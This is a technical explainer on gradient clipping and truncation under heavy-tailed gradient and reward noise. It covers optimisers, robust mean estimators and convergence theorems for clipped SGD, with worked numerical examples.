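# Gradient clipping and truncation under heavy-tailed gradient and reward noise: stability and bias in large-model training

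## What are gradient clipping and heavy-tailed noise?

Gradient clipping is used in training neural networks to scale down any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit before it updates the model. Heavy-tailed noise is random error in which extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. The two are related because statisticians cap extreme values when they average heavy-tailed data, and some researchers believe that gradients in deep learning are heavy-tailed.

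### Stochastic gradients and optimisers

A neural network's parameters can be written as a vector θ. Training lowers a loss f(θ), which measures how badly the network predicts its data. The gradient ∇f(θ) holds the slope of the loss for each parameter and points in the direction of steepest increase, so training moves the opposite way. Computing the gradient over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) before every step would take far too much computation, so the training program draws a random batch of examples and averages their gradients. This average, the stochastic gradient g, is an estimate of ∇f(θ), and the difference g − ∇f(θ) is the gradient noise. The noise averages to zero over all the batches the program could have drawn.

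The simplest way to use g is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where η is the learning rate and t counts the steps:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

Under SGD a gradient 100 times longer than usual moves the parameters 100 times as far. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum of past ones:

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + gₜ, θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η mₜ

When β is 0.9, a common choice, random errors from successive batches partly cancel, but about 35% of a single huge gradient is still in the sum ten steps later.

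Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced the optimiser from which most language-model training descends. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε)

Here m̂ₜ = mₜ/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ₜ = vₜ/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for both averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The default settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If every gradient doubles, m̂ and √v̂ both double, so the step stays the same. Kingma and Ba point out this invariance and note that each parameter moves by at most roughly η in a typical step.

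Under Adam, clipping has an effect only because it shrinks some gradients more than others, since shrinking them all by the same factor would change almost nothing. A very large gradient affects training partly through v, which stays high for a while afterwards and makes the following steps too small. This lasts about 1,000 steps at the default β₂ and about 20 steps at 0.95, the value given in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

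Current recipes also use two later optimisers, AdamW and Muon. AdamW is Adam with a separate step that shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole, and the size of the update stays roughly fixed however large the gradient is. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the open frontier models of this kind released since 2025 with disclosed recipes use Muon as the main optimiser and keep AdamW for parts such as embeddings and output heads. Much of the mathematics of clipping, however, concerns plain SGD. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) caution in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that convergence results for Adam do not carry over directly to clipped SGD. Results for clipped SGD are not guaranteed to carry over to Adam either.

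### Ways of clipping

Norm clipping with threshold λ replaces g by

clip(g, λ) = g · min(1, λ/‖g‖)

where ‖g‖ is the length (norm) of g, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A gradient shorter than λ passes through unchanged. A longer one keeps its direction and comes out with length exactly λ. A lower learning rate would also limit the large steps, but it would slow down every ordinary step as well, which is the reason *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for preferring clipping against occasional large gradients.

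Coordinate-wise clipping replaces any gradient entry above λ with λ and any entry below −λ with −λ. This generally changes the gradient's direction.

Batch clipping averages the examples' gradients and then clips the average, whereas per-example clipping clips each gradient before averaging. Per-example clipping is mainly used in differential privacy, which adds random noise to the gradients to hide what any one person's data contributed. Koloskova and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee holds only if each individual gradient has a bounded norm, which clipping ensures.

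Take a model with two parameters, a threshold of 1, and a batch of two examples with gradients (3, 4) and (−1, 0). Their average is (1, 2).

| Rule | Gradient that reaches the optimiser | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No clipping | (1, 2) | 2.24 |
| Batch clipping by norm | (0.45, 0.89) | 1.00 |
| Batch clipping, coordinate-wise | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Per-example clipping by norm | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 |

Per-example clipping shortens (3, 4) to (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (−1, 0) alone, since that gradient already has length 1. The long gradient no longer outweighs the short one, so the first entry of the combined gradient changes sign and the first parameter moves the other way.

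### Clipping in a language-model training step

Language-model pretraining normally uses batch clipping by norm. The baseline in *Sonar-MoE* (2026) follows the standard order of computing the gradients in a backward pass through the network, clipping the global gradient norm across all parameters to 1.0, and then taking one AdamW step. PyTorch's clipping function, *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, computes one norm over all the gradients as if they formed a single vector, so an outlier in one layer shrinks the update of every layer. Clipping this way also requires the complete gradient, so *Sonar-MoE* rules out clipping for a memory-saving scheme that updates each parameter during the backward pass.

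The threshold of 1.0 is a convention. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists it for open models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls it typical. How often the gradient norm exceeds this threshold varies widely between runs. In the training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, clipping acted on only 0.16% of steps once training had settled, always on isolated steps. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual language models, logged the gradient norm at all 366,211 updates in each of 32 runs. After the initial warmup, between 98.7% and 99.99% of those norms exceeded 1, with typical values around 3.

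Clipping in OPEN-1B guarded against rare outliers. In the bilingual models, it shortened nearly every gradient to the clipping threshold, though this may have changed the updates little because AdamW rescales its steps. Anyone proposing a theory of clipping has to specify which of these two situations it describes.

### Origin in recurrent networks

Clipping was first used in deep learning as a fix for recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and apply the same weights at every step. In his 2012 doctoral thesis on language models, Tomas Mikolov limited the error gradients arriving at hidden units to the range from −15 to 15. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) changed this entry-by-entry rule to norm clipping in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, so that every step would remain a descent direction for the current batch.

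Pascanu and colleagues addressed the problem of exploding gradients. In a recurrent network reduced to one linear unit with weight w and starting state x₀, the state after t steps is x₀wᵗ, and its derivative with respect to w is t·x₀·wᵗ⁻¹. For x₀ = 1 and t = 50, this derivative is about 0.3 when w is 0.9 and about 5,300 when w is 1.1. The second derivative grows in the same way, which led them to conjecture that the loss surface contains steep walls beside wide, smooth valleys. An ordinary gradient step taken at such a wall moves the parameters far across the valley. A step of bounded length returns them to the smooth region nearby, where training can continue.

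In their test of next-character prediction on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, clipping lowered SGD's error on unseen text from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. The error on the training text also fell, which suggested to them that clipping had solved an optimisation problem rather than prevented overfitting. They advised choosing the threshold by looking at the average gradient norm over many updates, and found that training was not very sensitive to the exact choice.

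The steep wall would be there even if every step used the exact gradient over all the data, so this argument doesn't depend on noise. It doesn't use robust statistics either.

### Heavy tails

The noise-based explanation of clipping came later and depends on how often extreme values occur. A random quantity's typical size can be defined as its median absolute value, so that half of all draws are smaller in magnitude. A Gaussian (bell-curve) quantity exceeds ten times its typical size about once in 65 billion draws.

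A Pareto distribution behaves quite differently. In its simplest form the size of a draw is at least 1, and the probability that it exceeds u is

P(|X| > u) = u^(−α), for u ≥ 1

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The chance that the Pareto quantity exceeds ten times its typical size is ½ · 10^(−α), which is one in 2,000 for α = 3 and one in 63 for α = 1.5. Over 100,000 training steps with one draw per step, the Pareto quantity with α = 1.5 would exceed that threshold about 1,600 times, and the Gaussian almost certainly never would.

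The tail index α also determines which moments are finite. The moment of order q is the average of |X|^q, which for this Pareto distribution equals α/(α − q) when q < α and is infinite otherwise. With α = 1.5, the average size is 3, but the variance is infinite because it depends on the moment of order 2. The variance computed from a finite sample is still finite, but it never settles as the sample grows, because occasionally a new draw is far larger than all the earlier ones. Averaging also reduces error more slowly. Halving the typical error of a batch average takes about four times as many examples when the variance is finite, and about eight times as many when α is 1.5.

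Researchers define "heavy-tailed" differently. *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees* (Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues, 2026) studies noise for which the probability of exceeding u in size falls like u^(−α), with α between 1 and 2, so the variance can be infinite. Koloskova and colleagues use the term when they assume only that the noise has finite variance, which is also true of Gaussian noise. A theorem for "heavy-tailed noise" in their sense does not cover the infinite-variance case.

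### Rewards, policies and ratios

Language models also learn from rewards. In reinforcement learning the model writes whole answers and each answer receives a score, the reward r. For *DeepSeek-V4* the scores came from test cases and rule-based checkers where answers were easy to verify, and from a model acting as judge where they were not. The model in this setting is a policy: it gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability π_θ(y|x). Training tries to raise the expected reward J(θ), whose gradient, the policy gradient, is

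∇J(θ) = E[r · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

The reward multiplies the whole expression, so an extreme reward makes an extreme gradient. To reduce the noise, most methods subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, called the advantage, instead. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-V4's specialist models, samples several answers to one prompt and takes their mean reward as the baseline. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 0.75 for the correct answer and −0.25 for each of the others. GRPO then divides these advantages by the spread of the group's rewards.

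The answers often come from a slightly older copy of the policy, because generating them is slow and the program reuses each set for several updates. The importance ratio corrects for this mismatch by weighting each token by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the copy that generated it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so it would be weighted 100 times as heavily as a token whose probability hasn't changed. GRPO and its predecessor PPO (proximal policy optimisation) therefore limit the effect of ratios outside a band around 1. This ratio clipping applies to individual tokens in the loss, before the gradient is computed, and a training run can use it together with norm clipping.

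### Stability and bias

Researchers have offered different explanations for why training with these caps is stable. Pascanu and colleagues pointed to steep walls in the loss. Nekrasova and colleagues name heavy-tailed gradient noise as "one explanation" for the usefulness of clipping, and strong theorems support it. Whether those theorems account for the stability of language-model training depends on how the gradient noise is distributed there and whether clipping helps for the reason the theorems give.

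The caps can also bias the result. Suppose that at the true minimum of a loss with one parameter, nine batches in ten give a gradient of −1 and the tenth gives +9. The average is zero, so SGD does not drift on average. Clipping at 1 turns the +9 into +1, the average becomes −0.8, and training moves away from the minimum. Koloskova and colleagues proved that when the noise is only assumed to have bounded variance, clipped SGD cannot in general reach the true optimum, however small the steps. It settles instead at a point that gives less weight to whatever produced the rare large gradients. The question of bias is how far that point is from the true optimum, and whether a model trained there has in effect been trained on a noticeably different objective.

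## Why do statisticians truncate extreme values, and what does it cost?

A stochastic gradient is a sample mean, so the statistical problem behind clipping is how to estimate a mean from data that contain rare, very large values. In the simplest case, the data are single numbers, and a statistician uses N independent draws from an unknown distribution with standard deviation σ to estimate its mean μ. Truncating the largest draws makes a badly wrong estimate much less likely, but it introduces a bias.

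### How the sample mean fails

Estimators are usually judged by their average squared error. For the sample mean of N observations, this error is σ²/N for every distribution with variance σ², and no other estimator has a better worst case. In *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, Catoni (2010) instead studied how large the error can be, except with a small probability δ. A bound of this kind is called a high-probability guarantee, and δ is its failure probability.

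If the only thing known about the distribution is σ, the guarantee for the sample mean comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Except with probability δ, the error is at most

σ / √(Nδ)

Better estimators achieve an error of order

σ √(log(1/δ) / N)

where log is the natural logarithm. The two formulas depend on N in the same way and differ in δ. Take σ = 10, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001. The first formula gives 3.2 and the second gives 0.26.

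*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) gives a construction that shows the sample mean can be this inaccurate. With the numbers above, one draw in ten million equals 31,623 and the rest equal 0, so the true mean is 0.003 and the standard deviation is 10. About one in a thousand samples of 10,000 draws contains the large value, and the mean of such a sample is 3.16.

Any method can also improve on this only up to a limit. In their survey *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) prove that for every estimator there is a distribution with standard deviation σ for which the error exceeds σ√(log(1/δ)/N) with probability at least δ. Their proof uses two distributions that almost always give 0, but one occasionally gives +c and the other −c. If these nonzero values are rare enough, a sample often contains only zeros,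 and the estimator must then return the same answer for both distributions even though their means differ.

The gap between the two formulas widens quickly as δ shrinks, and δ must be small when many estimates all have to be right. Catoni's example is model selection, where choosing 10 parameters out of 100 means comparing about 17 trillion candidates. A training run of 100,000 steps involves far fewer estimates, but keeping the chance of even one failure below 0.001 can still require a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per step. At that level, the Chebyshev bound in the example is 1,000, and the better formula gives 0.43.

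By the central limit theorem, the sample mean eventually performs well if the distribution stays fixed and the sample keeps growing. Catoni suggests that this is one reason its weakness went unnoticed for so long. The weakness also appears outside contrived distributions. In experiments on mixtures of two or three Gaussians with 100 to 2,000 draws, Catoni's estimator could shorten confidence intervals by more than 25%.

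### The truncated mean

The simplest remedy is the truncated mean, which replaces every draw larger than λ in absolute value with 0 and then averages. Bubeck and colleagues analysed it for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with random rewards. Clipping replaces these draws with ±λ instead, but the same argument applies to both.

Suppose the moment of order α is bounded, E|X|^α ≤ σ^α, for some α between 1 and 2. When α = 2, this bounds the average square of the draws. When α < 2, the variance may be infinite, and σ is then just a measure of scale.

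Truncation loses the part of the mean that comes from draws beyond λ. For any such draw |X| = |X|^α / |X|^(α−1), which is at most |X|^α / λ^(α−1). Taking averages gives

bias ≤ σ^α / λ^(α−1)

For the draws that remain, X² = |X|^α · |X|^(2−α), which is at most |X|^α · λ^(2−α), so

second moment ≤ σ^α λ^(2−α)

The second moment is finite even when the original variance is not. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded variables, then limits the error in either direction, except with probability δ, to

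σ^α / λ^(α−1) + √(2 σ^α λ^(2−α) log(1/δ) / N) + λ log(1/δ) / (3N)

The first term is the bias. The second is ordinary random variation, and the third allows for the largest values that truncation lets through. Raising λ lowers the first term and raises the third. They balance, up to a constant, at

λ = σ (N / log(1/δ))^(1/α)

and every term is then of order σ (log(1/δ)/N)^((α−1)/α).

In the running example with α = 2, λ is about 380. The bias is at most σ²/λ = 0.26, and the general error scale is also 0.26. Adding the three terms with their constants gives about 0.72, less than a quarter of the 3.2 for the plain mean. If the bound holds only for α = 1.5, with the same σ, the threshold rises to about 1,280 and the error scale to 0.88. Heavier tails therefore require a higher threshold, because extreme values contribute more of the mean. The larger error is unavoidable, since Lugosi and Mendelson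 report a matching lower bound for every α in this range.

Capping large draws at λ adds less bias than discarding them. Discarding adds the most bias when all the large draws lie just above λ, because it removes values that capping would hardly change. The worst case for capping is when the large draws are at 2λ, which gives a bias of σ²/(4λ), or 0.07 in the example.

One defect of the truncated mean is that it truncates draws based on their distance from zero, even if they are close to one another. If all the draws were near 1,000 and λ were 380, it would return 0.

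### Median-of-means and Catoni's estimator

The median-of-means estimator doesn't require a threshold or a value for σ. It splits the draws into k equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the k averages. If each block has m draws, its average is within 2σ/√m of μ with probability at least 3/4, by Chebyshev's inequality. The median can be farther than that from μ only if at least half of the block averages are, which happens with probability at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes that probability at most δ.

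In the example, this means 56 blocks of about 179 draws and an error bound of 1.5. The single value of 31,623 distorts the mean of only one block, so it has little effect on the median. The method also works when the variance is infinite, and its error bound then depends on N in the same way as the truncated mean's.

Catoni's estimator starts from the fact that the sample mean is the number y that solves Σ(Xᵢ − y) = 0. Each draw pulls on y in proportion to its distance. Catoni weakens the pull of distant draws by solving

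Σ ψ(s(Xᵢ − y)) = 0

where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x, and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). Near zero ψ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary draws count in full. Far from zero it grows only logarithmically. The scale s is roughly √(2 log(1/δ)/(Nσ²)), so the distance at which damping sets in, 1/s, grows with the square root of N.

Since e^ψ(x) never exceeds 1 + x + x²/2, its average has an upper bound that depends only on the mean and variance of the data. The proof can therefore use an exponential bound, which would otherwise require very light tails, for any distribution with finite variance. This bound turns the 1/δ into a logarithm. In the example, 1/s is about 257, so the value of 31,623 counts as about 2,300 and moves the estimate by 0.23, compared with 3.16 for the sample mean.

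Catoni also allows a version of ψ that is flat beyond 1, which is close to a plain cap. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (2023) extends the estimator to data with infinite variance and a bounded moment of order between 1 and 2.

The table gives the two-sided error bound that each proof guarantees in the example, with a total failure probability of 0.001. The last column shows what a program must store if the draws arrive one at a time.

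| Estimator | Guaranteed error | Must know σ? | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 3.16 | No | One running sum |
| Truncated mean | 0.76 | Yes | One running sum |
| Median-of-means | 1.5 | No | 56 block averages |
| Catoni's estimator | 0.39 | Yes | All 10,000 draws |

Catoni's estimator has the smallest error, and according to Lugosi and Mendelson the constant in its bound is the best possible. When σ is unknown, a further procedure can adapt to it, but this roughly doubles the error. Storage matters more for gradients, because each one has as many entries as the model has parameters. Keeping 56 block averages would take 56 times the memory of one gradient. Truncation needs only the current gradient and a threshold, which partly explains why training programs use it.

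All three robust estimators also depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that this is unavoidable when we know only that the variance is finite, because no single estimator can then achieve the σ√(log(1/δ)/N) rate at both moderate and very small δ. A threshold must therefore be chosen for a particular confidence level as well as for the data.

### Clipped gradients

For vectors, the survey describes an estimator by Catoni and Giulini that is exactly per-example clipping by norm. It shrinks vectors toward zero, which Lugosi and Mendelson call "somewhat arbitrary and unnatural", so its error bound grows with the length of the true mean. As a remedy, they describe first making a rough estimate of the mean, then clipping only each vector's difference from that estimate.

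Nekrasova and colleagues prove the version of the trade-off that applies to a clipped stochastic gradient g. Suppose the noise satisfies E‖g − ∇f‖^α ≤ σ^α and the true gradient is no longer than half the threshold, ‖∇f‖ ≤ λ/2. Then

‖E[clip(g, λ)] − ∇f‖ ≤ b σ^α / λ^(α−1)

E‖clip(g, λ) − ∇f‖² ≤ v σ^α λ^(2−α)

The first line bounds the clipping bias, and the second bounds the average squared error of one clipped gradient. The constant b lies between ½ and 1, and v lies between 1 and 3/2. The powers of λ are the same as for single numbers. The number of parameters does not appear because σ measures the length of the whole noise vector. At α = 2, b is ½, so the bias in the running example is at most 0.13.

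The condition on the true gradient ensures that clipping happens only when the noise is large. Without it, a threshold of 1 could shorten a noiseless gradient of length 3 to length 1. The bias would be 2, but the formula with σ = 0 would give zero.

This limits where the lemma is useful. In the small bilingual models described earlier, typical gradient norms were around 3 and the clipping threshold was 1. If the true gradient was longer than 0.5, the lemma does not apply. If it was shorter, the typical length of the noise must have been at least 2.5. The bound on the bias at α = 2 is then about 3 or more, which is several times the length of the true gradient. The lemma is much better suited to runs like OPEN-1B, where clipping acted on isolated steps.

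Nekrasova and colleagues also prove both bounds under a weaker condition, that the probability of noise longer than u is at most (σ/u)^α. Pareto noise with tail index 1.5 meets this tail condition at α = 1.5, though the bounds then have larger constants (b is about 2.8 and v about 4.9). The moment condition covers such noise only at a smaller α, which gives a slower rate, because the noise's moment of order 1.5 is infinite. At α = 2, the second bound under the tail condition gains a logarithmic factor that cannot be removed.

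N is the number of examples in the batch with per-example clipping, and the number of steps with batch clipping, where each step supplies one draw and the parameters accumulate the clipped gradients over the run. In *Clipped or Unclipped?*, Suvorikova, Gladin and colleagues (2026) bound the error of such an accumulated average by the same three parts as in the Bernstein bound: random variation, the largest permitted steps, and bias. They point out that clipping acts on the true gradient and the noise together. Their bias term therefore depends on the size of the full stochastic gradient, which can be much larger than the noise when training is far from a minimum.

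### The best threshold grows with the sample

The balanced threshold is proportional to N^(1/α). With σ = 10, δ = 0.001 and finite variance, it is 38 for 100 draws, 380 for 10,000 and about 3,800 for a million. The error scale falls from 2.6 to 0.26 and then to 0.026. Averaging more draws reduces the random variation, so the threshold can be higher, which reduces the bias from truncation.

This improvement is lost with a fixed threshold. Discarding all draws above 38 could still leave a bias of 2.6 after a million draws, a hundred times the error possible with the growing threshold. Similarly, the theorems that guarantee clipped SGD converges to the optimum use a threshold that rises with the length of the run, whereas the usual threshold in language-model training is fixed at 1.0. The same issue arises when rewards are truncated. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*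 (Zhuang and Sui, 2021) contrasts its rising threshold with the fixed reward limits common in deep reinforcement learning.

A fixed threshold is closer to classical robust statistics, which Catoni distinguishes from the problem here. Classical methods assume that most of the data follow a known model and the rest are contamination. They set the truncation level by the amount of contamination and often estimate a centre that equals the mean only when the distribution is symmetric. Catoni truncates at much higher levels because the rare large draws are genuine and belong in the mean. Rare large gradients also belong in the mean if they come from valid training examples, since the loss is an average over all of those examples.

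Choosing λ also requires a value for σ, which is rarely known. The threshold can be set from the data instead. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a trimmed mean that uses half of the sample to find a high and a low quantile, then limits the other half to the range between them. It achieves the σ√(log(1/δ)/N) rate for every distribution with finite variance and withstands some deliberate corruption of the data. However, the constants in the proof are loose. For the example's 10,000 draws, the guaranteed error is 3.8, slightly worse than Chebyshev's bound for the plain mean.

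### When there is no bias, and when there is no benefit

The bias bounds describe the worst case. If the noise is symmetric and the true mean is zero, capping removes equal amounts from both sides, so the bias is zero at every threshold. Both conditions hold at a minimum of the loss when the gradient noise is symmetric, so clipping does not push training away from such a point.

Both conditions matter. Suppose the true gradient is 0.5 and the noise is +10 or −10 with equal probability. The stochastic gradient is then 10.5 or −9.5. Clipping at 1 turns these into +1 and −1, which average to 0, so the true gradient is lost even though the noise is symmetric. When the noise is asymmetric, as in the earlier example of nine small gradients and one large one, clipping introduces bias even where the true gradient is zero.

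Truncation can also bring a cost without a benefit. For Gaussian data the sample mean is already optimal, and Suvorikova and colleagues show that in a simple one-parameter problem with Gaussian noise every fixed threshold makes averaged SGD less precise in the long run. They also compare the methods when the noise has a finite moment of some order p above 2. Up to constants, the error of the unclipped average is then

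σ √(log(4/δ)/N) + σₚ δ^(−1/p) N^(−(1−1/p))

where σₚ is the noise scale measured by the moment of order p. Clipping improves only the second term, and that term shrinks faster than the first as N grows. With p = 4, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the first term is 0.029σ and the second is 0.0056σ₄. Unless σ₄ is more than about five times σ, the second term is the smaller one and removing it gains little. With p = 2 it is 0.32σ and dominates the error. The statistical case for clipping is therefore strong when the variance is barely finite or infinite, and much weaker when the noise has four finite moments of moderate size.

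## What do the convergence theorems for clipped gradient descent guarantee?

A convergence theorem bounds the error that remains after K training steps. Training is harder to analyse than the average of a fixed sample because each gradient changes the parameters used to compute the next one. When the noise variance may be infinite, clipped SGD with a well-chosen threshold converges as fast as any method can in the worst case. When the variance is finite, clipping mainly reduces the chance that a single run ends with a large error.

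### SGD with infinite-variance noise

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, give a short proof that unclipped SGD can fail. Take one parameter θ and the loss f(θ) = θ²/2, whose gradient is θ and whose minimum is at 0. The stochastic gradient is θ + ξ, where the noise ξ has mean zero and infinite variance. One SGD step gives

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(θₖ + ξ) = (1 − η)θₖ − ηξ

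Squaring this produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the noise does. What remains is

E[θₖ₊₁²] = (1 − η)² E[θₖ²] + η² E[ξ²]

The last term is infinite for every positive η, so the expected squared gradient is infinite after a single step, even if training starts at the minimum. A smaller or decaying learning rate doesn't help unless it depends on the observed gradients. With clipping, no step is longer than ηλ, so the expected squared gradient stays finite after any number of steps.

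This result concerns an average over all possible runs, which a few extremely bad runs can make infinite. A typical run may still end near the minimum. For example, if E|ξ|^1.5 is at most σ^1.5, the long-run average of |θ|^1.5 under unclipped SGD is at most 2√η · σ^1.5, which shrinks as the learning rate η shrinks.

Other theorems show that plain SGD does converge under heavy-tailed noise. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, point out that these theorems assume a bound on a moment of the whole stochastic gradient, not just the noise. This assumption excludes θ²/2 when θ can be arbitrarily large, because its gradient is then unbounded.

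### Rates and lower bounds

Zhang and colleagues use the moment condition from the previous section, E‖g − ∇f‖^α ≤ σ^α. Neural-network losses are non-convex, meaning that they can have many separate valleys and flat places, so the theory promises only a small gradient and not a low loss. If the loss is also smooth (its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved), the gradient norm under clipped SGD falls like

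K^(−(α−1)/(3α−2))

A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upwards at least at some minimum rate everywhere. For such losses Zhang and colleagues bound the moment of the whole stochastic gradient and keep the parameters in a bounded region. The gap between the loss and its minimum then falls like

K^(−2(α−1)/α)

The rate for convex losses, which have no separate valleys but may be nearly flat in places, is in between, at K^(−(α−1)/α). The table shows the factor by which the number of steps must grow to halve the error.

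| α | Gradient norm, non-convex | Loss gap, convex | Loss gap, strongly convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 1.2 | 256 | 64 | 8 |

At α = 2 these are the usual rates of unclipped SGD, so clipping does not speed up average convergence when we know only that the variance is finite.

Zhang and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for the non-convex and strongly convex cases. For any algorithm that uses K stochastic gradients, they construct a problem on which its expected error is at least a constant times the same power of K, so no algorithm can improve on these exponents without further assumptions.

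Such assumptions can still reduce the error by a constant factor. Liu (2025), in *Clipped Gradient Methods for Nonsmooth Convex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, compares the size of the whole noise vector with the size of the noise along the direction where it is largest. The squared ratio is the effective dimension, which is 1 if all the noise lies along one line and can be about as large as the number of parameters if the noise spreads evenly across directions. For convex losses, Liu's bound on the expected error is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of d^((2−α)/(2α)), where d is the effective dimension. With α = 1.5 and d = 1,000,000, this factor is 10. The power of K stays the same, and the improvement disappears at α = 2.

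### Guarantees for a single run

A bound on the expected error only weakly limits the error in a single run. If the expected loss gap is ε, the gap in a particular run could still exceed ε/δ with probability δ. Armacki, Bajović and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization* that individual runs matter more for large models because even one run is expensive.

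Clipping replaces the factor 1/δ with a power of log(1/δ). Nekrasova and colleagues credit the first such guarantees to Nazin and colleagues (2019) and Gorbunov and colleagues (2020), who assumed finite variance. Sadiev and colleagues (2023) extended them to noise with a bounded moment of any order α between 1 and 2.

For a convex loss, the proof starts from the squared distance between the parameters and the minimiser θ*. Write g̃ₖ for the clipped gradient at step k, R for the starting distance and θ̄ for the average of the parameters over the run. Expanding the squared distance after each step, adding up all K steps and using convexity gives

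f(θ̄) − f(θ*) ≤ R²/(2ηK) + (η/2) · average of ‖g̃ₖ‖² + average of ⟨g̃ₖ − ∇f(θₖ), θ* − θₖ⟩

The term R²/(2ηK) comes from the initial distance to the minimizer. Clipping keeps the squared lengths in the middle term at or below λ². The last term is the average error of K clipped gradients, weighted by the remaining distance to the minimizer. Bounding it is the same mean-estimation problem as before, with K in place of N, so the best threshold grows like K^(1/α).

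The last term would be hard to control if the parameters could drift arbitrarily far from θ*. Nekrasova and colleagues prove that they stay within √2 · R of it throughout the run, except with probability δ. Their learning rate and threshold satisfy

ηλ = R / (40 log(4(K+1)/δ))

For K = 100,000 and δ = 0.001, no single step can move the parameters farther than about R/800. In a longer run, the learning rate is lower and the clipping threshold is higher, but the maximum step length barely changes. One extreme gradient therefore cannot undo much of the run's progress.

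With ℓ = log(4(K+1)/δ), the resulting bound on the loss gap is, up to constants, the largest of three terms:

LR²ℓ/K, σR(ℓ/K)^((α−1)/α), σ₁²LR²(ℓ/K)^(2(α−1)/α)

The last term covers noise that grows with the true gradient, at a rate measured by σ₁. This noise does less harm in the long run because the exponent on K in its term is twice as large. The constants are too large to predict an actual loss, since the middle term is about 2.4σR for α = 2 and the values of K and δ above. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error scales.

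Clipped and unclipped SGD differ most clearly in how the required number of steps depends on δ. With finite variance, Suvorikova and colleagues' guarantee for unclipped SGD requires a number of steps proportional to 1/δ, compared with log(4/δ) for clipped SGD. At δ = 0.001, these factors are 1,000 and 8.3. They note that combining several independent runs could also reduce the chance of failure, but this would multiply the cost of training a large model.

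Armacki and colleagues fix a target for the gradient norm and study the probability that the run still hasn't reached it after t steps. For clipped SGD with α below 2, this probability eventually shrinks at least as fast as

exp(−C t^(4(α−1)/(3α−2)) / log t)

where C depends on the problem and the target. At α = 1.5 the power of t is 0.8, whereas earlier bounds implied only 0.4. For unclipped SGD they prove a rate of exp(−Ct/log t) when the noise has a fixed maximum size. Clipping is thus unnecessary for a rapidly shrinking failure probability if the noise itself is bounded.

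### Losses with very steep regions

One convergence theorem can cover both heavy-tailed noise and steep regions of the loss, which are separate reasons for clipping. Ordinary smoothness limits the curvature to a constant L everywhere, while the weaker (L₀, L₁)-smoothness condition lets it grow with the gradient norm, up to about L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖.

An example is f(θ) = e^θ + e^(−θ). Starting from θ = 10, where the gradient is about 22,000, unclipped gradient descent diverges for any learning rate above about 0.0009, even without noise. With a clipping threshold of 1, it converges at a learning rate of 0.1. The parameter moves by 0.1 per step for about 95 steps, until it is close to the minimum.

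El Bakkali El Kadi, Chezhegov and colleagues (2026), in *High-Probability Convergence of Clipped SGD*, prove a single-run guarantee for convex losses of this kind with heavy-tailed noise. Treating such a loss as ordinarily smooth can multiply the curvature constant by exp(L₁R), which is about 485 million when L₁R = 20. Their bound replaces this exponential with L₁R, which appears only in the noise term. Their clipping threshold still grows like K^(1/α) once noise dominates. Without noise, a fixed threshold of about L₀/L₁ is enough, so a constant threshold is easier to justify by steepness than by noise.

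### When clipping does not improve accuracy

Suvorikova and colleagues extend their comparison of clipped and unclipped averages, for noise with a finite moment of some order p above 2, to SGD on convex losses that keeps the parameters in a region of diameter D. The bounds with and without clipping share their leading terms and differ mainly in the corrections for rare large gradients:

- unclipped: D σₚ δ^(−1/p) K^(−(1−1/p))
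- clipped: D Gₚ (log(4/δ)/K)^(1−1/p)

Here σₚ is the scale of the noise, and Gₚ is the scale of the whole stochastic gradient. For p = 4 and ignoring constants, the unclipped correction is smaller than the clipped one at δ = 0.001 whenever σ₄ is below about 0.87 G₄, but at δ = 10⁻⁸ only when σ₄ is below about 0.09 G₄. Clipping therefore helps most when failure must be extremely unlikely. For any fixed δ, both corrections become negligible as K grows.

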